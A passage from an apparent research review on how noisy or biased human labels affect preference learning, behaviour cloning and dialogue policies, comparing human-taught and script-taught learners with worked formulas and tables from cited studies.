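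The form of the data probably explains much of the high figure. Pan and colleagues define an item as a prompt with a single answer, but the people who labelled HH-RLHF chose between two answers. Presumably the chosen answer was then labelled "good" and the rejected one "bad". The rejected answer in a pair of excellent answers would then be labelled "bad", and the chosen answer in a pair of poor ones would be labelled "good". A model given one answer at a time would classify both differently from their labels, even if the person chose correctly both times.

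The method can also miss errors. If most labellers prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the model learns to predict that preference, so the method doesn't flag the resulting errors. Labels with a low estimate, such as 1.44%, are easy to predict but may still be wrong. The table is also poor evidence that people are noisier than machines, since HelpSteer, labelled by people, has a lower estimate than UltraFeedback, labelled by a language model.

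### Reliable people who disagree

Two perfectly consistent people can disagree because they want different things, though low agreement between people is often taken as a sign of unreliability. Suppose two labellers each misreport their own preference 10% of the time, and their true preferences differ on a quarter of the pairs. On the other three quarters, they agree 82% of the time. Where their preferences differ, they agree only if exactly one of them misreports, which happens 18% of the time. Their overall agreement is 66%. Putting that number into the test-retest formula gives an ε of 22%, more than twice the true rate.

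Disagreement between people can be separated from each person's own inconsistency by measuring both on the same task. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) collected scores for ambiguous pictures and repeated part of the exercise five months later. The rank correlation was 0.673 between different people and 0.788 between a person's old and new scores. Since people's own scores were far from perfectly consistent, part of the difference between any two people came from individual inconsistency.

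In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators agreed with each other more about whether two answers had a similar form than about whether they had a similar meaning. When the same people rated 24 pairs again, they repeated their exact score for meaning 19 times and for form 18 times. That difference is too small to interpret with so few repeats, but there is no sign that individuals were less consistent about meaning, even though they disagreed with each other more about it. The case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise traced disagreement mainly to stable differences between annotators, and found that some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed.

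Stable differences between labellers can come from their values or from different readings of the question. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently every time they are retested. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their choices. Those who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label.

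Explanations can also expose mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators gave reasons for their labels on 500 items of the same task, and later judged whether their own and each other's reasons were valid. The number of items with more than one label fell after annotators reviewed their own reasons, and fell further after they reviewed each other's. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore error that annotators could recognise when they saw the reasons again, but some items still had more than one label after all the checks.

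## What does noise do to learning in theory?

More data can average out random errors but not systematic ones, as the booking clerks Ines and Tomas illustrated. Simple models show how much extra data is needed to offset random errors, how far systematic errors can mislead a learner, and how small errors in copied actions add up over a long task.

### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose a teacher prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and a slip reverses the label with probability ε. A label in favour of A then arises in two ways: the teacher prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. The probability of seeing such a label is

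p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The flips therefore multiply the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. If the teacher prefers A 60% of the time and ε is 25%, only 55% of the labels are for A.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same formula applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to preference labels without a separate reward model. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting model predicts p′ instead of p.

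A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. With n labels, the share favouring A has a standard error of about 0.5/√n when p′ is near one half. The gap is twice the standard error when n = 1/(p′ − ½)². Since flips multiply the gap by 1 − 2ε, they multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Noise rate ε | Gap multiplied by | Labels favouring A if p is 60% | Labels needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
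| 0% | 1 | 60% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 58% | 156 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 55% | 400 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 52% | 2,500 | 25 times |

With that many labels, the majority favours the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. When the teacher's preference is strong, far fewer labels give the same error rate. If the teacher always prefers A and ε is 25%, three quarters of the labels favour A, and about 16 labels are enough.

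When ε is below 50%, p′ is above 50% exactly when p is, so random flips slow learning but don't change the order of any two options. At ε = 50% the labels are random, and above that they reverse the order.

Flips do distort the sizes of the gaps between scores, which can matter when a policy's results vary. Suppose people compare outcomes with a baseline worth 0, and ε is 25%. A reward model that ignores the flips will score an outcome worth 3 at about 0.98 and an outcome worth 1.2 at about 0.55, which is the correct order. But a policy that earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth 1.5 on average, more than a guaranteed 1.2. Under the distorted scores, the first policy averages 0.49 and the second 0.55, so training would favour the worse policy.

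The table treats each pair of answers separately, but a trained model can combine evidence from similar pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed this for DPO and related methods. They assumed that prompts form two clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere, and that the preferred answer in one cluster is the rejected answer in the other. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the trained model picks the right answer for almost every new prompt until ε comes close to 50%. The gap between this threshold and 50% shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 makes it about eight times narrower.

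More scattered clusters need much more data. The margin also contains the factor (2 + γ)/γ, where γ measures how compact the clusters are. This factor rises from 2 when γ is 2 to 21 when γ is 0.1, and offsetting that increase would take roughly 100 times as many examples. The theorem also assumes that flips are independent and that training stops while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value.

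Flipped labels are hard to remove. A program can look for them by their high training loss, since a good model gives them lower probability than correct ones. Liang and colleagues calculated how close a DPO model must be to its final predictions before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. If the true preference in each pair is 60% and ε is 30%, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values, compared with 10 points when there is almost no noise.

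### Systematic error moves the optimum

Suppose a short answer is worth one point more than a long one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an unbiased teacher would choose the short answer 73% of the time. Another teacher always gives the longer answer two extra points for its length. This teacher therefore scores the long answer one point higher, and would choose the short one only 27% of the time.

By contrast, if a teacher has no bias but 40% of their labels are flipped at random, about 55% of the labels favour the short answer. The table shows the chance that a majority vote picks the short answer, which is the better one.

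| Number of labels | Random flips, ε = 40% | Two-point bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 62% | 5% |
| 101 | 82% | Less than one in a million |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | Practically zero |

More labels rescue the learner from a very noisy teacher. With the biased teacher, the learner's best hope is a small, lucky sample.

When answers can be many different lengths, the teacher's bias toward longer ones changes which length scores highest. Suppose the best answer is 200 words long, and answers lose points with the square of their distance from that length, so that being 100 words off loses one point and being 200 words off loses four. If the teacher adds a point for every 100 words, the total score peaks at 250 words. Random flips would flatten the original curve but leave its peak at 200. More data from the biased teacher brings the learner's estimate closer to 250.

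A bias can mislead the learner even when the noise rate is low, as with Tomas. Suppose a teacher always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in nine pairs out of ten. A reward model trained on those labels may learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained to score highly on that model can then write answers much longer than any the teacher saw.

### Can several imperfect teachers correct each other?

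Adding more teachers helps if their errors are independent, but they may share a bias. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a learner can gain from extra teachers when each may differ from an ideal teacher.

In this model, learning takes K rounds. In each round, the learner and a fixed reference policy both attempt the task, and each of M sources, which may be people or programs, picks the better attempt. An ideal teacher would prefer the learner's attempt with probability p*, but the source prefers it with some other probability. The difference between these probabilities is the source's deviation in that round, and each source's deviations may add up to at most a budget ω over the K rounds.

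Regret measures what the learner loses along the way. It adds up, round by round, how far the learner's chance of beating the reference policy falls short of the best policy's chance. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, Shi and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to the order of

√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than the larger of these two terms, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Extra sources reduce only the first term, so adding them helps little once ω exceeds about √(K/M).

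That point comes early. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, √(K/M) is 50, and ω reaches 50 when the average deviation is half a percentage point per round. If the average deviation is five points, ω is 500, and going from four sources to 16 lowers the sum from 550 to 525.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses only two options. One beats the reference policy with probability ½ + Δ and the other with probability ½, where Δ is ω/K. Every source answers at random. This stays within the budget because the answers deviate from the ideal only when the learner picks the better option, and then only by Δ. But the labels look the same whichever option is better, so the learner can only guess. On average, it picks the worse option in half the rounds and loses ω/2 in total, however many such sources it has.

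Treating the labels as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a deliberately bad case in which a standard algorithm that pools all labels equally has regret of the order of ω√K over K rounds. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and an ω of 10, its regret is about 1,000, compared with 60 for their method, which gives less weight to comparisons the learner is unsure about. Both figures leave out constants.

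If a teacher has a constant bias, their total deviation, ω, grows with every round. The teacher who adds two points for length, for example, deviates by 46 percentage points each time the short answer is compared with the long one. When ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, K, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink towards zero.

But the budget is a crude measure because it also counts random flips. A flip rate of 10% turns a 73% preference into 68%, a deviation of nearly five points, but leaves the order of the options unchanged. The ω term is the damage from the worst deviations of a given total size, and many real deviations will do less damage. For example, if half the teachers favour long answers and half favour short ones, their biases may largely cancel.

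Extra sources also don't help the learner learn how its environment works, because they all judge the same attempts. When the learner has to learn this too, the bound has another term, which grows with √K and doesn't depend on M.

### Small copying errors over a long task

Each preference label concerns one comparison, but a cloned policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects the next situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can therefore compound, and gives a bound on the total loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

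*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. Let q be the chance that the learner departs from the teacher's action at any one step, and H the number of steps. The first error comes at step t with probability q(1 − q)^(t−1). Suppose the learner is then lost, because the teacher's demonstrations contain nothing like its new situation, and it fails at every step from t to H. The expected number of failed steps is

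Σ q(1 − q)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to H

which is roughly qH²/2 as long as qH is small. With a q of 1%, a task of 10 steps loses 0.53 steps on average, a task of 20 steps loses 1.97, and one of 40 steps loses 7.2. If the learner could recover immediately from each error, the losses would be only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Noise in the demonstrations matters here because it can make the teacher's actions harder to predict and so raise q.

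This argument takes q as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a learner needs and found that the number depends on whether the teacher is consistent. They assumed that the learner's network can represent the teacher's policy exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and is trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual one for cloning.

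If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, as most scripts do, then after n complete demonstrations of a task of length H, the learner's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most on the order of H/n. To keep the shortfall within a fixed number of points, the learner then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H. If the teacher's actions vary, the shortfall can be on the order of H/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H². A task ten times as long would need ten times as many demonstrations from the script, and in the worst case 100 times as many from the variable teacher.

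The worst case arises only when the teacher varies between actions that differ in value. Foster and colleagues' bound for variable teachers depends on a variance, the sum of the squared advantages of the teacher's actions over the task. Ruth, the clerk who opens her calls in several ways, has zero variance if all her openings work equally well. The number of demonstrations she must supply then grows with the length of the task about as slowly as a script's, although it may be larger at every length. A typing error that ruins a booking adds to the variance. If no single action can lose more than a fixed number of points, however long the task, H again replaces H² in the bound.

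Their shortfall compares the learner with the teacher's actual behavior, including her mistakes. A clone that mistypes one booking in ten, as Ines does, therefore has no shortfall. A policy that always takes her most frequent action would copy her less accurately but do the job better.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with trained neural networks as teachers. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the rewards to stay comparable across task lengths, and the clone's shortfall did not rise significantly on longer tasks. The shortfall did rise with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the teacher needing a more complex policy for longer strings of brackets.

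### Averaging two good routes

Strategy variability can cause a crash even if no teacher makes a mistake. Imagine a robot facing an obstacle. Half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees to the left and half 30 degrees to the right. A learner that outputs a single steering angle a, and trains by minimising the squared error, has an average loss of

½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

The loss is lowest at a = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Steering 30 degrees either way would be safe, but its loss is 1,800, twice as high. More demonstrations in the same proportions would leave the minimum at zero. If 70% of people go left, the average is 12 degrees to the left, which may still not clear the obstacle.

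The same averaging works well on random noise. If every demonstrator aims 30 degrees to the left but has a shaky hand, the robot steers close to 30 degrees.

A learner can avoid the crash by predicting a probability for each angle and choosing one of the likely ones. Foster and colleagues note that practitioners use such policies to model behaviour with several distinct modes. Dialogue policies usually work this way because actions such as asking for the area and recommending a hotel can't be averaged.

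### When inconsistency is informative

Perfect consistency can also hide something the learner needs. An oracle labeller picks the better clip 100% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so its answers reveal the order of the clips but not the distance between them. People who follow the Bradley-Terry formula pick the better clip 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. With enough labels, the learner can turn these percentages back into gaps:

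r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

An oracle's ranking of single outcomes doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are in value, so it can't settle whether a 50% chance of 3 points is better than a certain 1.2. A designer could get this information from an oracle by asking about combinations, such as whether one 3 and one 0 together are better than two outcomes of 1.2. Varied human answers provide it without special questions.

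Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) extended this argument from noisy choices to biased ones in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people who plan their actions in one of eight irrational ways, such as being too optimistic or looking only a few steps ahead. A learner observed the actions and calculated the probability of each possible reward function. When the learner had an exact model of the person's irrationality, seven of the eight types had at least one setting from which it learned more than from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

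Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so a learner can infer little about their preferences from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake, even by leaving the road, while one who cares less about it merges. The simulation had four possible reward functions. The learner gained almost nothing from watching the driver with the longest planning horizon, and typically gave the true function a probability of 25%, the same as a blind guess. That probability was about 50% when it watched the most short-sighted driver.

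Chan and colleagues also prove that in some situations rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy Bradley-Terry choices identify it completely. This is an extreme version of the gaps of 1 and 3. The result assumes that the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities, which in practice would take unlimited observations.

The learner gets this benefit only if it has a suitable model of the person. Even in the Bradley-Terry case, the percentages determine only the product of the gap and the rationality factor β, so a gap of 3 with a β of 1 gives the same percentages as a gap of 1.5 with a β of 2. If the learner doesn't know that some answers are randomly flipped, it will underestimate the gaps.

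Mistaking a bias for random noise is worse. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes the person plans far ahead but makes random errors concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In some of Chan and colleagues' simulations, this kind of mistake left the learner with a worse estimate than it had before watching anyone.

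The model of the person need not be exact. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often much better than assuming random noise. For example, the choices of the teacher who adds two points for length imply that the short answer is one point worse, when it is actually one point better. A designer who assumes a bias of 1.5 points will estimate that the short answer is half a point better, which understates the difference but ranks the answers correctly. A designer who assumes a bias of only 0.5 points will still rank the long answer first.

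Behaviour cloning gains nothing from this, because it copies the short-sighted driver's actions without inferring what the driver wanted. Chan and colleagues' study also provides no direct evidence from real people. They used simulations because people have a mixture of biases that researchers can't assign to them, and because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the learner's answer against it.

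## How do dialogue policies taught by people compare with those taught by rules?

In the most direct comparison, Cordier and colleagues (2023) trained the same networks on human conversations and on demonstrations from a script. The booking policy cloned from human conversations succeeded about 14 percentage points less often than the one cloned from the script. A second team used both kinds of teacher to guide reinforcement learning and found a gap of about 7 points. But both teams scored their policies with a simulated user that the script suited almost perfectly, so neither gap isolates the effect of human noise.

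### The same network with two teachers

Cordier and colleagues trained several networks on the MultiWOZ dialogues and on demonstrations from ConvLab's hand-written policy. The simplest was a flat network, which takes the whole state of the conversation as one long list of numbers. It has to learn separately how to ask for a hotel's area and how to ask for a restaurant's.

A graph-structured network instead has one node for each slot, such as the area or the day, and one for the general state of the conversation. Each node computes its output from its own information and the average of the messages it receives from the nodes. The slot nodes share weights, so what the network learns about asking for one slot carries over to the others. The best version used a single graph network for all domains and a hand-written rule to choose the current domain, such as hotels or trains.

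The researchers trained policies on 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 randomly chosen dialogues, repeated the training ten times from different random weights, and tested the policies on 500 new conversations with the simulated user. A conversation counted as successful only if the policy gave all the information the user requested and every booking met the user's constraints.

Graph networks did much better than the flat network when data was scarce. In a short training run on scripted dialogues, the flat network stayed below 40% success even with more than 100 dialogues, while the graph networks passed 60% with 10 dialogues and 80% with 100. When trained on human dialogues, the graph networks passed 50%.

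Cordier and colleagues then compared the best network with the script in two tests. In the first, the policy and the simulated user exchanged dialogue acts directly. In the second, which used the full system, they exchanged sentences.

| Policy | Success, acts only | Booking, acts only | Success, full system | Booking, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written script | 97.3% | 98.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
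| Cloned from the script | 95.4% | 98.5% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| Cloned from people | 81.0% | 76.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

(Success can be higher than the booking rate, presumably because some users had nothing to book.)

The gap between the two clones was 14.4 points in the first test and 14.6 in the second, so language understanding reduced both clones' performance by about the same amount, at least with a simulated user. The human-taught clone fell furthest behind on booking. In the acts-only test, its booking rate was 21.8 points lower than the rule-taught clone's, while it supplied 90.7% of the requested information, compared with 98.8%.

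Conversation lengths in the acts-only test suggest that the human-taught policy failed mostly by getting stuck, and seldom by ending a conversation early with a wrong booking. Its successful conversations averaged 16.5 turns, but all its conversations together averaged 20.7, so the 19% that failed must have averaged about 39. Cloned policies tend to get stuck when they reach a situation that is missing from the demonstrations.

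The choice of network may matter more than the choice of teacher. ConvLab's own flat network, trained with several passes over all of the roughly 10,000 human dialogues, succeeded in 35.9% of conversations in the full system. The graph network learned from the same corpus and reached 68.1%. This difference is twice the gap between teachers, but the comparison is not controlled, because the 35.9% comes from ConvLab's published results and that network could output several acts per turn.

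### What volunteers thought

Cordier and colleagues also invited volunteers from their research institution to chat with one of the three systems, without telling them which. Afterwards, the volunteers said whether they had reached their goal and whether they were satisfied.

| Policy | Dialogues | Satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written script | 27 | 92.6% | 83% to 100% |
| Cloned from the script | 44 | 50.0% | 35% to 65% |
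| Cloned from people | 30 | 36.7% | 20% to 54% |

The intervals for the two clones overlap widely. With samples this small, a difference of 13 points or more would turn up about one time in four even if the policies were equally good. The researchers would have needed over 200 dialogues for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 13-point difference.

The difference between the script and its clone is much less likely to be due to chance. The two were almost equally successful with the simulated user, but with people the clone's satisfaction rate was 43 points lower. Noise from human teaching can't explain this, because neither policy had a human teacher. Cordier and colleagues point out that volunteers were impatient, made typing errors and wrote short, ambiguous messages such as "What is the name?", from which the language component could not reliably identify the domain.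 The clones had trained only on successful conversations, which contained few examples of recovering from a misunderstanding.

### Teachers that guide reinforcement learning

A dialogue policy trained only to imitate its teacher copies the teacher's habits, but one that also learns through practice can develop better ones. In *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) compared a rule-based teacher with teachers trained on human dialogues. Each teacher helped train a reinforcement learning policy that practised on ConvLab's simulated user.

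The learner needs a guide because it has 300 possible acts at each step and finds out only at the end of a conversation whether it succeeded. Without demonstrations, the same algorithm reached a success rate of just 11.9% after 2.5 million steps. The researchers therefore used deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method first developed for Atari games, which Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and colleagues had already adapted to dialogue in *Show Us the Way* (2020). The program stores the guide's conversations permanently in the learner's memory, alongside the learner's own attempts. The learner estimates the value Q(s, a) of each act, and training adds a penalty when the guide's act doesn't come out clearly ahead:

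penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, guide's act)

ℓ is zero for the guide's own act and a fixed margin for any other act, 0.8 in most of these experiments. Suppose the learner assigns a value of 5.0 to the guide's act and 4.5 to the best alternative. Adding the margin raises the alternative to 5.3, so the penalty is 0.3. The penalty disappears once the guide's act leads by at least 0.8. The learner can do better than its guide because it also receives rewards from its own conversations.

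Gordon-Hall and colleagues tested four guides. The first was ConvLab's script. The second was a classifier trained on labelled MultiWOZ dialogues to predict the clerk's next act. The third predicted only whether the clerk would give information, ask for it or do something else, and the program then picked a random act of that type. The fourth learned from the text of the conversations, without labels, to judge whether a reply fitted the user's message, and the program then picked at random among the acts whose wording fitted.

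| Guide or policy | Success | Success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Script as guide | 98.3% | Not tested |
| Act classifier as guide | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Type classifier as guide | 85.0% | 92.9% |
| Reply judge as guide | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| Act classifier alone (cloning) | 61.0% | 76.0% |

The figures in the first four rows are averages over three training runs. The script itself succeeded in all 1,000 test conversations.

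Practice removed most of the disadvantage of human data. The act classifier succeeded in only 61.0% of conversations when it acted as the policy itself, but a learner that used it as a guide succeeded in 91.7%, 6.6 points below the learner with the scripted guide. A guide can make mistakes as long as it leads the learner to enough successful conversations to learn from.

### Fine-tuning on successful dialogues

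The last column of the table shows the effect of Reinforced Fine-tune Learning, or RoFL, which Gordon-Hall and colleagues designed to adapt a guide trained on human dialogues to the simulator. It works as follows:

1. The guide talks to the simulated user, for 2,000 dialogues in most of the experiments.
2. At the end of each conversation, the program adds up the reward. If the total is above 70, it saves every situation in the conversation together with the act the guide chose.
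3. At regular intervals, the program retrains the guide on these saved examples, so the next conversations come from an updated guide.
4. The program then freezes the guide and uses it to generate the demonstrations for the learner's permanent memory.
5. The learner starts practising, with those demonstrations to steer it.

The second step treats every act in a successful conversation as correct, although a policy can ask a pointless question and still complete the booking. For the reply judge, the researchers also used the failed conversations as examples of replies that didn't fit.

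Fine-tuning helped weak guides the most. The learner guided by the type classifier improved by about 8 points, and the one guided by the act classifier improved by less than one. Gordon-Hall and colleagues also trained guides on conversations from other collections, covering tasks such as booking flights and cinema tickets. With these guides, fine-tuning raised success from 85.0% to 91.0% for the type classifier and from 26.6% to 68.9% for the reply judge, which started low because the language in those collections was so different.

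RoFL also raised the success of the act classifier alone by 15 points, without new human data or corrected labels. Part of the classifier's original shortfall may therefore have come from differences between the MultiWOZ conversations and the simulator's. But retraining a policy on its own successes could also reduce errors it had learned from wrong labels, so the gain doesn't rule out label noise as a cause.

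### The script suits the test

ConvLab's simulated user follows hand-written rules, and its scoring rule checks a list of requests and constraints. Gordon-Hall and colleagues describe the scripted policy as "written specifically for ConvLab", and it fits well enough to get a perfect score. The scripted demonstrations also came from conversations with the same simulated user that later tested the clones. A policy cloned from the script is therefore tested in familiar situations, while one cloned from MultiWOZ is tested with a user unlike the tourists in its training data.

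*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a shared rule can affect scores. The researchers built six simulated users for a restaurant service. Three chose what to do next by hand-written rules, and three had learned this from human conversations. The researchers trained one policy on each simulator by reinforcement learning, then tested every policy on every simulator. One policy trained on a simulator that had learned from human data succeeded in 99% of conversations with that simulator and in 30.5% with a rule-based one.

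They also had about 100 online workers talk to each policy and say whether it had solved their problem, counting "partially" as half. Averaging the study's results by type of simulator gives these figures:

| Policies trained with | Success on scripted simulators | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted simulators | 84% | 87% |
| Simulators learned from human data | 26% | 74% |

Policies trained on human-like users scored 58 points lower than those taught by rules when scripted simulators were used to evaluate them, but only 14 points lower when people evaluated them. They did worse partly because the simulators they trained with rarely made some requests, such as asking for anything else.

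The comparison isn't exact. Human data shaped the simulated users in this experiment, whereas it served as the teacher in the other two studies. The 84% also includes tests of each policy on its own simulator, and would be 80% without them. Even so, if ConvLab's simulator has a similar effect, the 14-point gap between Cordier and colleagues' clones overstates the difference customers would notice.

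How well a hand-written policy performs can depend on clean input. *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation* (Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues, 2020) used such a policy to guide reinforcement learners and corrupted some of the simulated user's acts. In a laptop-shopping task with a 30% error rate, the hand-written policy succeeded in 76.1% of conversations, and a learner that had replayed its demonstrations succeeded in 84.6%. In a simpler restaurant task at the same error rate, the hand-written policy stayed ahead, with 89.6% against 85.4%.

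### When people do the scoring

Systems with hand-written policies have also done well with real users, so the simulator can't fully explain their success. Takanobu and colleagues had 100 online workers talk to each of five complete systems. The one with a hand-written policy succeeded in 62% of conversations, compared with 23% for DAMD, a network trained on MultiWOZ to do the whole job. With the simulated user, their scores were 80.9% and 48.5%, a slightly narrower gap.

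However, the policy was only part of the difference. Another system in the same test had the same kind of hand-written policy but a different component for tracking what the user wanted, and it succeeded in only 27% of conversations. *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021) also suggests that the other components matter. The researchers trained those components on additional, artificially varied data, and 20 people tested the results. Systems with this training did significantly better than the ordinary rule-based system, whether their policy was hand-written or learned, which the researchers attribute to better understanding of what people wrote.

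*The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) reports on a competition in which 12 teams built travel assistants for the MultiWOZ tasks. A system with an elaborate hand-written policy won the simulated test with 88.8% success. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early large language model, won the human evaluation, succeeding in 68.3% of conversations. *Task-Oriented Dialogue System as Natural Language Generation* (2021) describes this system as a single model that did the work of all the separate components. The results show that the system that performs best in simulation may not perform best with people. They don't show that human demonstrations are better than scripted ones, because GPT-2 had already learned from a great deal of other text.

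### How much of the gap is noise?

Valid differences between clerks probably account for some of the gap. On MultiWOZ test conversations, Gordon-Hall and colleagues' act classifier matched the human clerk's next act 21.5% of the time, yet it completed 61% of its conversations with the simulated user. If every mismatch were a serious mistake, that completion rate would be almost impossible, since the chance of five matches in a row is about 0.05%. Many of the mismatches must have been acceptable alternatives or harmless additions. Each of the 300 acts is a fixed combination, so giving a hotel's name and asking about the area counts as a different act from giving the name alone.

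The variety in human demonstrations makes them harder to learn from when there are few of them, and Cordier and colleagues found that policies needed more data to imitate people than to imitate rule-based experts.

Wrong labels must also contribute, since Gordon-Hall and colleagues used the original, uncorrected version of MultiWOZ. But neither study trained the same policy on both corrected and uncorrected labels, so their results don't show how many points the errors lowered performance by.

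To separate these causes, researchers could train one network on equal numbers of dialogues from five sources, changing one thing at a time:

| Demonstrations | What a drop from the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| The script | (Starting point) |
| The script, choosing at random among valid acts | Strategy variability |
| The same, with wrong labels added at MultiWOZ's rate and in its typical patterns | Annotation errors |
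| People serving the simulated user, with labels as faulty as MultiWOZ's | Other human mistakes and habits |
| MultiWOZ | The mismatch between its conversations and the simulator |

Several hundred people should also talk to each policy without knowing which one it is. If the gaps between policies shrank when people scored them, the simulator's rule would explain part of those gaps. An easier first step would be to train the network separately on the original and corrected versions of MultiWOZ, keeping everything else the same.

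### Language models as the new scriptwriters

Since 2024, much of the work on artificial training dialogues has used large language models to write them, though hand-written rules can still provide the plan. In *Leveraging Graph Structures and Large Language Models for End-to-End Synthetic Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Medjad, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a designer specifies a graph of the permitted steps, and language models turn it into conversations. The wording is more varied than a template would produce, but the designer still determines the possible steps.

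Training on generated dialogues can help. *DiaSynth* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on them scored well above the original models on BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer. Those scores don't measure whether a customer would get the right booking. The comparison was also with models that had no extra training, so it doesn't establish that training on generated dialogues works as well as training on human ones.

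Automatic scores can still disagree with human ratings. In *DuetSim* (2024), 20 people rated conversations by several simulated users. One version of the DuetSim simulator was among the best on automatic measures but did poorly with the human raters. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Ma (2025) compared human users with language models playing users under identical conditions. The two groups were similar in how useful they found the conversations and in whether they explored one topic at a time or several at once. These results are more relevant to choosing who tests a policy than to choosing who teaches it.

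*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (October 2026) compares real and generated conversations between doctors and patients. Experts and a language model each rated 50 of both kinds on several criteria. The experts' average scores ranged from 9.67 to 10 for the real conversations and from 7.51 to 8.49 for the generated ones. The language model's scores were much closer together, at 8.78 to 9.18 for the real conversations and 8.40 to 9.06 for the generated ones. Fine-tuning on the generated conversations still improved most of the models the researchers tested, including how well they covered the necessary questions and kept control of the consultation.

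## What changes when people replace a scripted labeller in games and simulated control?

Games and simulated robots allow a more direct comparison than booking dialogues, because a person and an oracle labeller can answer the same question about the same two clips. In experiments published between 2017 and 2026, policies trained on human labels usually scored somewhat lower than those trained on oracle labels. Human labels led to higher scores on a few tasks, and random mistakes explain only part of the shortfall on the others.

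### A standing ant and an overtaking car

Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, using labels from both human labellers and a scripted oracle. For each robot task, they collected 700 human labels and compared the results with those from training on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. For each game, they collected 5,500 human labels. They told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, and had them play each game for five minutes before labelling it.

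On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient. On most games, people did about as well as the oracle or slightly worse, and their 5,500 labels often worked about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. If random flips were the only cause of the gap, the formula 1/(1 − 2ε)² would imply a noise rate of about 11% for the games and up to 15% for the robot tasks. Those rates are plausible, but the researchers also suggested that contractors labelling the same run may have judged by different standards, and that their uneven pace could have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of the learner's behaviour.

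Human feedback clearly beat the oracle's on the Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. People were instructed to prefer the robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. This seems to have worked as reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

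Shaping also helped in Enduro, a racing game in which the player must pass other cars. A learner that tries actions at random rarely passes any. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their feedback outscored even the one trained on the true reward. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the human-taught policy never beat the first level. The researchers thought clips of one or two seconds might be too confusing for people to judge.

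The human results come from a single run per task, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks.

### Hitting the ball instead of scoring

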